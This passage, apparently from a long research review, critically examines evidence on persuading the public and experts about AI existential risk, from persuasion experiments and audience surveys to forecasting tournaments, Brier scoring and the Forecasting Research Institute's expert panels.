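A randomised trial could show whether such conversations work. Investigators would invite researchers to a paid conversation about the future of AI, as Gates did, and record their views beforehand. They would then assign each person at random to one of three 45-minute conversations. In one, an interviewer worried about AI would present the alignment and shutdown arguments. In another, an equally well-prepared sceptic would present the case against them. People in the comparison group would talk with an equally friendly interviewer, for the same pay, about something unrelated to catastrophe, such as whether the field relies too much on benchmarks.

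If people enjoy being listened to, all three groups should call the conversation valuable. Differences between the groups would then come from what the interviewers argued. If the worried interviewers and the sceptics moved people equally far in opposite directions, that would be evidence of persuasion but not of accuracy. With more money, the investigators could add a group that hears both sides.

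To measure understanding, the experimenters could ask everyone to explain the shutdown argument and the best objection to it. A sceptic and a worried researcher would grade the answers without knowing each person's group. To measure opinion, the experimenters could reuse the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. They could check papers, grants and job changes in public records instead of relying on people's memories. To reduce the pressure to please the interviewer, a separate team should send the follow-up surveys after a week, six months and a year, without mentioning the conversation.

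Accuracy is harder to measure. The investigators could score people's forecasts for the next year, but if a conversation leads people to expect faster progress and the year happens to be a fast one, they will seem to have better judgment even if they were only lucky. Recruiting more people wouldn't fix this, because everyone is forecasting the same year. A fair test would need dozens of questions, many of which don't depend on the overall speed of progress.

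The number of participants depends on how small an effect the investigators want to detect. About half of AI Impacts' latest respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a conversation with a worried interviewer raises that share from 50% to 65% six months later, while the comparison group stays at 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

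(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167 people.

If 10% drop out, the investigators would need to start with roughly 190 people per group, or 570 in all. Detecting a rise of only ten points would take about 385 per group before allowing for dropouts. If 15% of people took a new action after a conversation about risk, as in Gates's follow-up, and half that share did so in the comparison group, detecting the difference would take about 275 per group.

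Arkose put its total cost at around $1,000 per call, which suggests a budget of about $570,000 for the smaller trial. Recruiting participants could be harder than raising the money, because at Arkose's response rate the investigators would have to invite nearly 25,000 researchers, more than AI Impacts did for any of its surveys. Generous payment would probably help, as it did for AI Impacts. Members of the public are far easier to recruit, and experimenters have already tested arguments about AI risk on them.

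## Experiments and audience surveys with the public

AI Impacts, which also surveys researchers, has tested arguments about AI risk on ordinary Americans. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four quick polls of about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

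At first, the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument. For example, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI will help people invent other catastrophic technologies, followed by the counterargument that inventing such a technology doesn't make anyone highly likely to use it. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. People often lowered their estimate while calling the argument fairly compelling, which confused the pollsters.

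When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3%, presumably percentage points. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, chance would produce a gap this big about 6% of the time, so it isn't clear that the arguments raised people's estimates.

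The counterarguments seem to have had more effect than the arguments, but this doesn't show that they were better, because participants read them last and may have followed whatever they had just read. One reader suggested printing a reply under each counterargument and thought this might reverse the result again. AI Impacts also compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning participants to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

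### How the answer format changed the estimates

Participants gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers far more often, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice. Some of these changes were presumably accidental. People with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which is odd because someone who goes from 6% to 20% would still press the 5–25% button.

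The answer format also affected the estimates people gave before reading anything, with those who used buttons starting substantially lower. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suspects that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Because the format had such a large effect, as it did in Ezra Karger's study of college graduates, an average change of 1.3% is hard to interpret.

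AI Impacts included an irrelevant argument as a control. The pollsters introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about AI contributing substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. People may not distinguish relevant arguments from irrelevant ones, or the poll may have been too noisy to show that they do. If the 500 people were spread evenly, each argument had about 45 readers, of whom only about 16 changed their estimate, so another poll could easily rank the arguments differently.

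The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people often use it in public to justify concern about AI. A good explanation, from one reader of the results, is that the argument gave 5% as an example of the substantial probability experts assign to extinction, while the participants' own median was 11% and their average 24%. Someone who starts at 11% and trusts the experts should lower her estimate.

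Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports much larger effects from similar readings. In a pilot, 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said they had become more concerned. Wilson concludes that concern about AI is highly tractable. But the pilot had no control group, and participants didn't rate their concern before and after reading. Instead, Wilson asked whether the reading had affected their concern and offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned", which could have encouraged participants to give the answer they thought was wanted. The text on expert opinion came second of the four, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

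### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for 35 minutes and took questions for 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, including that language models may be better at interpreting human values because they learn from human writing.

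Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the audience's answers to an anonymous survey before and after the event. They adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment and told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 chose the same range both times.

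| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Before the event, people who said they knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to everyone else's. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more. If the self-described experts were better informed, the event moved newcomers' estimates away from those of the people whose judgement deserved more trust. But the experts may have had little reason to change their estimates because they already knew the arguments. Eight of the ten experts didn't change their answer,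 and the two who lowered it are too few to show a pattern. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask about prior familiarity until after the event, when people impressed by new material might have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.80 points, among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and take this as further evidence of real changes in belief. That may be right, but a gifted speaker with a bad argument could have the same effect. Experts disagree so much on this question that an hour's introduction could also reasonably leave someone less sure than before.

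The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments. The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it started, their average estimate was already about three times that of AI researchers on a similar question in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who skipped the second may have been less impressed. Anonymity reduces demand effects but doesn't remove them when people answer the same questions straight after the talk. The size of the rise is also uncertain because people chose from seven ranges, so a change from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 points.

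Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so a sceptic would reasonably want someone else to repeat it, even though he and Kestin acknowledge most of its other weaknesses. Kestin raised objections during the conversation, but Soares could answer each one. In AI Impacts' early polls, the counterarguments came last and estimates fell. A tendency to follow whichever side speaks last would explain both results, though the studies differ in many other ways.

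### Fear, hope and identifiable victims

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning people different things to read. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused only on the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of the articles.

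The fearful article raised people's perception of existential risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fearful article less credible than the others.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles weren't statistically significant. Johanna suggests that hopeful readers were more likely to think regulation would work. The fearful article increased support the most for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in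 the next six months.

The study is better evidence about the effects of these particular articles than about the effects of fear and hope. It used only one article for each tone, and the articles may have differed in other ways. Participants reported their emotions after reading, so some may have felt afraid because they had already concluded that the risk was high. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely.

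*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment by Tabi Ward with 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia. They read a story about a harm such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim, while others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but the ones about individual victims raised it significantly more. Participants also found those stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference.

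In Ward's experiment, statistics showing how common a harm is had less effect than a story about one victim, though such a story gives readers almost no information about frequency. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, described a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. One commenter objected that concern is a poor target unless people also come to understand something true. Ward's team don't claim that more concern is better, and they mention that the television series *Chernobyl* may have frightened people too much about nuclear power.

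### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the focus on extinction often say it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

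In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

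The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
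| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study supports the distraction hypothesis, and the third study didn't reproduce it. The third study's margin of error, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.3 points either way, so it could have missed a small fall but probably not one of 0.42. In the first study, reading about extinction if anything made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms too. Every group in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

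These ratings let participants score both kinds of harm highly, but newspapers and legislatures have to choose because their space and time are limited. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank some outcomes in the earlier studies, which is closer to a choice, but their article concentrates on the separate ratings. The headlines were also a single brief exposure, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes made the more modest claim that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

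Many critics are more concerned about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Experiments on readers can't settle that question. One institutional argument is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which crowd out work on current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps, arguing that ChatGPT may have caused both the worry and the investment, and that more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from addressing current harms.

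### The case for concrete harms

Some people who want stronger AI regulation think campaigners should talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that politicians act on issues voters care strongly about, and that years of warnings about extinction have not made AI one of them. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after famous researchers signed a public statement about it, but searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

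Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. Even someone who finds all four messages moving has to call one the least compelling. Respondents also didn't sign a petition or contact a politician, as campaigners want people to do. In focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental-health theme.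 The theme's other two messages averaged zero, meaning that people chose them as best and worst about equally often.

The other experiments also cast doubt on the claim that much of the public may be unable to engage with warnings about extinction. Johanna's fearful article raised perceived risk and support for regulation, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. A warning about extinction can affect readers even if it appeals to them less than a message about children's safety.

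Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that coverage of one boy's suicide leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but they still recommend vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be". That could be good advice for winning attention. The deeper objection, if the aim is to improve people's understanding, is that readers may well end up with a less accurate idea of how common the harm is.

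Talking about jobs isn't misleading in itself, but learning how AI affects employment teaches people nothing about whether an advanced system would resist shutdown, which is what sceptics and worried researchers disagree about. Someone who supports regulation because she fears for her job may be satisfied with retraining and unemployment insurance, neither of which keeps a powerful system under control. She may also feel tricked if she later learns that the campaigners were mainly worried about extinction.

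A defender of concrete framing could reasonably reply that some policies, such as independent inspection of AI companies, would help with both kinds of risk, and that voters can support a sensible treaty without understanding the physics behind it. This supports concrete framing as a political strategy, but it doesn't show that the strategy helps the public judge the disputed risk. Some campaigners might hope that people who join because they worry about jobs will later come to understand the extinction argument. Researchers could look for early signs of this in Hoes and Gilardi's public data, because one group read only about immediate harms.

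Soares recommends the opposite in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks people should state their actual beliefs about AI, because listeners take a worry less seriously if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He criticises friends who helped draft SB 1047, a failed Californian bill that would have required annual safety reports from AI companies. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction. Candour at least lets listeners examine the speaker's actual worry. Soares's evidence that it also persuades people is mostly the warm response to his book, and he doesn't compare that with how the same people would have responded to a softer message.

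### An experiment with facts people could check

Research on conspiracy theories is a useful comparison because experimenters can say which answer is wrong. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then discuss that evidence with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

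The model seems to have reduced belief mostly by giving people facts. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), the experimenters removed the instruction to persuade but let the model give relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief still fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as in the standard version. When they stopped the model from using facts, the effect was about seven points weaker. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by ten points, with no significant difference between the two groups, though the researchers measured it only straight after the conversation.

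Most participants still believed the conspiracy theory afterwards, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. For most of these theories, a fall in belief is clearly a gain in accuracy, but nobody can tell whether raising or lowering someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe makes it more accurate. A conversation about AI risk could also mislead by leaving out facts that favour the other side, even if a fact-checker could confirm every claim in it.

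The AI-risk experiments measured people's opinions soon after they had read or heard some material. When the experimenters assigned the material at random, a difference between groups is good evidence that it changed people's answers, but much weaker evidence that they will still hold the new view a month later or act on it. The difference also doesn't show that people understood the argument, since they could have been responding to its tone.

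Experimenters don't need to know the true probability of catastrophe to test whether people respond to the quality of an argument's reasoning. They could write sound and flawed versions of the same argument, for and against concern about AI, and have both sceptics and worried researchers agree in advance which versions contain the errors. Each participant would read one version, with tone and length kept the same across versions. If the sound versions changed participants' estimates more than the flawed ones did, participants would be responding to the reasoning. AI Impacts' argument about music was a crude test of this kind, and its readers gave it one of the highest ratings.

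## Forecasting tournaments and calibration

Unlike the experiments with the public, forecasting tournaments can measure accuracy, at least on questions about the next few years. Organisers ask people to estimate the probabilities of precisely defined events, then score the estimates once the outcomes are known.

### Scoring a forecast

Tournaments usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between that number and the stated probability, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

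Suppose a tournament has ten questions and four of the events happen. Someone who always says 10% is off by 0.9 on four questions and by 0.1 on six, so her score, the average squared error, is (4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.33. Someone who always says 40% scores (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p.

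If four out of ten events happen, a forecaster who always says 40% is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, the separate skill of telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Grouping a forecaster's questions by the probability she gave separates them. Her calibration penalty is the average squared gap between the probability she gave for each group and the share of events in that group that happened. Her discrimination credit is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all events that happened. When four out of ten events happen overall, her Brier score is 0.24 plus the penalty minus the credit.

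| Forecasts | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on all ten questions | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 40% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 30% on the four that happened, 10% on the other six | 0.202 | 0.24 | 0.202 |
| 80% on the four that happened and one other, 0% on the remaining five | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The forecaster in the third row ranks the events perfectly but gives probabilities that are far too low, so calibration training could help her a lot. It would not help the person who always says 40%, who needs to learn more about the subject.

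### What training can do

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project competed in a tournament on world events that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probabilistic reasoning or no training. Welton Chang, Mellers and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with the control group over four years of tournaments. This gain is modest, though large for such brief training, and would lower a score of 0.25 to between about 0.22 and 0.235.

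People who practised more also forecast better. This is weaker evidence, because the investigators didn't assign practice at random and keener forecasters probably practise more.

The project also found superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts were unusually accurate. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of the participants, all of whom had volunteered. When investigators combined each group's forecasts, the superforecasters' score was about a quarter lower than the regular forecasters'.

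It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to AI risk. The training taught people to start from a comparison class, such as how often leaders in a similar position have lost power, and there is no obvious comparison class for extinction caused by AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems. The volunteers were also forecasting world events, so the trial can't show whether an hour of training would help machine-learning researchers forecast their own field.

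People may need separate training to estimate very small probabilities. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was around one in 300,000. She changed her guess to one in 70,000, which was close to Karger's answer of one in 50,000.

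But such examples can also mislead. In Karger's study of the public, they led people to give tiny estimates. When his team tried again without the smallest examples, several people chose the smallest number still on the list, so they may have meant only that the risk was very low. In 2024 Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate small probabilities, but he didn't yet know whether this would hold up.

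### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and biological risk. According to the recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted explanations that would persuade people to change their views in the right direction.

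Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and participants revised their forecasts again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could make a last revision. Participants explained their forecasts throughout and wrote more than five million words in total.

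The organisers paid cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. They also offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 (Clancy 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*). For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say.

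The table shows the final median forecasts for AI published by Rose Hadshar and the institute. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
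| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they weren't a random sample of the field. According to the full report, as quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

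Four months of discussion did little to bring the groups together. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI experts. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters' median also fell.

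Even that change may not have come from persuasion. Karger doesn't put much weight on it, because teammates' forecasts aren't independent and news about AI safety during those months could have affected the experts. According to reader comments on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the first and last medians cover different people, and the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen even if no one changed their mind.

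### Why so few people changed their minds

Some of the arguments were poor. Karger remembers experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Such exchanges were unproductive. In others, someone changed their forecast after being reminded of a fact they had forgotten.

The format didn't help either, because people wrote comments on a website instead of talking. One participant remembers spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls to work out why people disagreed. The institute tried a more structured format in a follow-up project on AI in 2023.

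In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view when an outcome is unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also fit people who sincerely think the danger will come later. Superforecasters were just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100, so the same bias could have kept their estimates low.

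Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. Many superforecasters apparently doubt later steps of the argument, such as the claims that people would hand control to dangerous systems or that AI could kill people in remote places.

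The organisers hoped that reciprocal scoring would help identify the better long-range forecasters. People who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the best fifth of the superforecasters and 0.24% among the best fifth of the AI experts, although the latter group had only five people. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on short-range questions.

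The superforecasters' better reciprocal scores are a weak reason to prefer their low estimates of extinction risk. They scored better because they were better at predicting each other, and many of them already knew each other's views. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance and assumes that others agree will be badly wrong about both groups, while someone who gives it 0.5% will be close to the superforecasters. Forecasters with low estimates could therefore have scored better even if the true risk were high.

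### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. It reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of four tests of AI systems.

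| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the same advances in language models drove all four results, so the rows are close to a single question, and a forecaster who misjudged those advances would have been wrong on every row.

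The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but that doesn't show that they were better forecasters. They may generally expect technology to advance quickly, which would make them more accurate about AI and less accurate about technologies that advance slowly. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

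Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

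Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter weren't clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that began in 2025. Each month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and compares their forecasts with the general public's. The institute says the wave published in June 2026 was the first to repeat a question from the original wave.

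The clearest comparison of forecasts with an outcome so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% on one set of problems by the time the institute published these forecasts. The paper concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

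The result is less dramatic in terms of problems solved. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while 14% would be about two. The four best models at the time of the survey had solved only one each, and three different problems between them. The experts still badly underestimated how soon a single model would solve five, but a test this small can't measure the error precisely.

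The institute's conclusion is more convincing because other forecasts of benchmark scores were also too low, including the tournament's from 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress in earlier forecasts, which Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. But all of this evidence concerns benchmarks, and companies work hard to improve their benchmark scores. Experts could underestimate those scores and still overestimate how quickly AI will change the economy.

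Forecasters also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On the programming question, a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best system to solve at least 60% of the hardest problems by 2030.

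The institute has made at least one serious mistake in reporting the panel's views. It asked members what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened. It then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) points out that these are different. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

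In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. These figures happen to be close to the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022 and the 12% that AI experts gave, though the 2022 forecasts did not assume either scenario.

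Nobody will be able to score those figures for a long time, but other questions in the same wave may resolve much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so someone who had correctly predicted that governments would soon intervene could still get no credit.

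### From two-year questions to 2100

People who have made accurate two-year forecasts seem to deserve more trust about 2100 than people who haven't. They have shown that they can weigh evidence and aren't wildly overconfident. The tournament's participants also beat the public on subjects as different as nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices, so at least some of the skill is general. Nobody has a record of forecasting the end of civilisation, so only indirect evidence of that ability is available.

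Near-term results can also test the reasons behind a long-term forecast. Some participants thought the risk was low because they expected AI progress to slow down. If progress keeps beating their forecasts, they should take that argument less seriously. But the survey after the tournament suggests that even if the median superforecaster became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, her estimate of extinction risk would rise only from about 0.2% to 1%, half of what the experts in that survey gave without assuming AGI. The rest of the disagreement is about what would happen once AGI existed, which better forecasts of AI capabilities can't settle.

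Karger doubts that the near-term questions can show who is right about the long run. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect an answer after two years. Participants who disagreed greatly about extinction made similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes would favour neither side. He adds that economists still disagree about why some countries grew rich, although they have all the data, and that forecasting the effects of AI over the rest of the century is harder.

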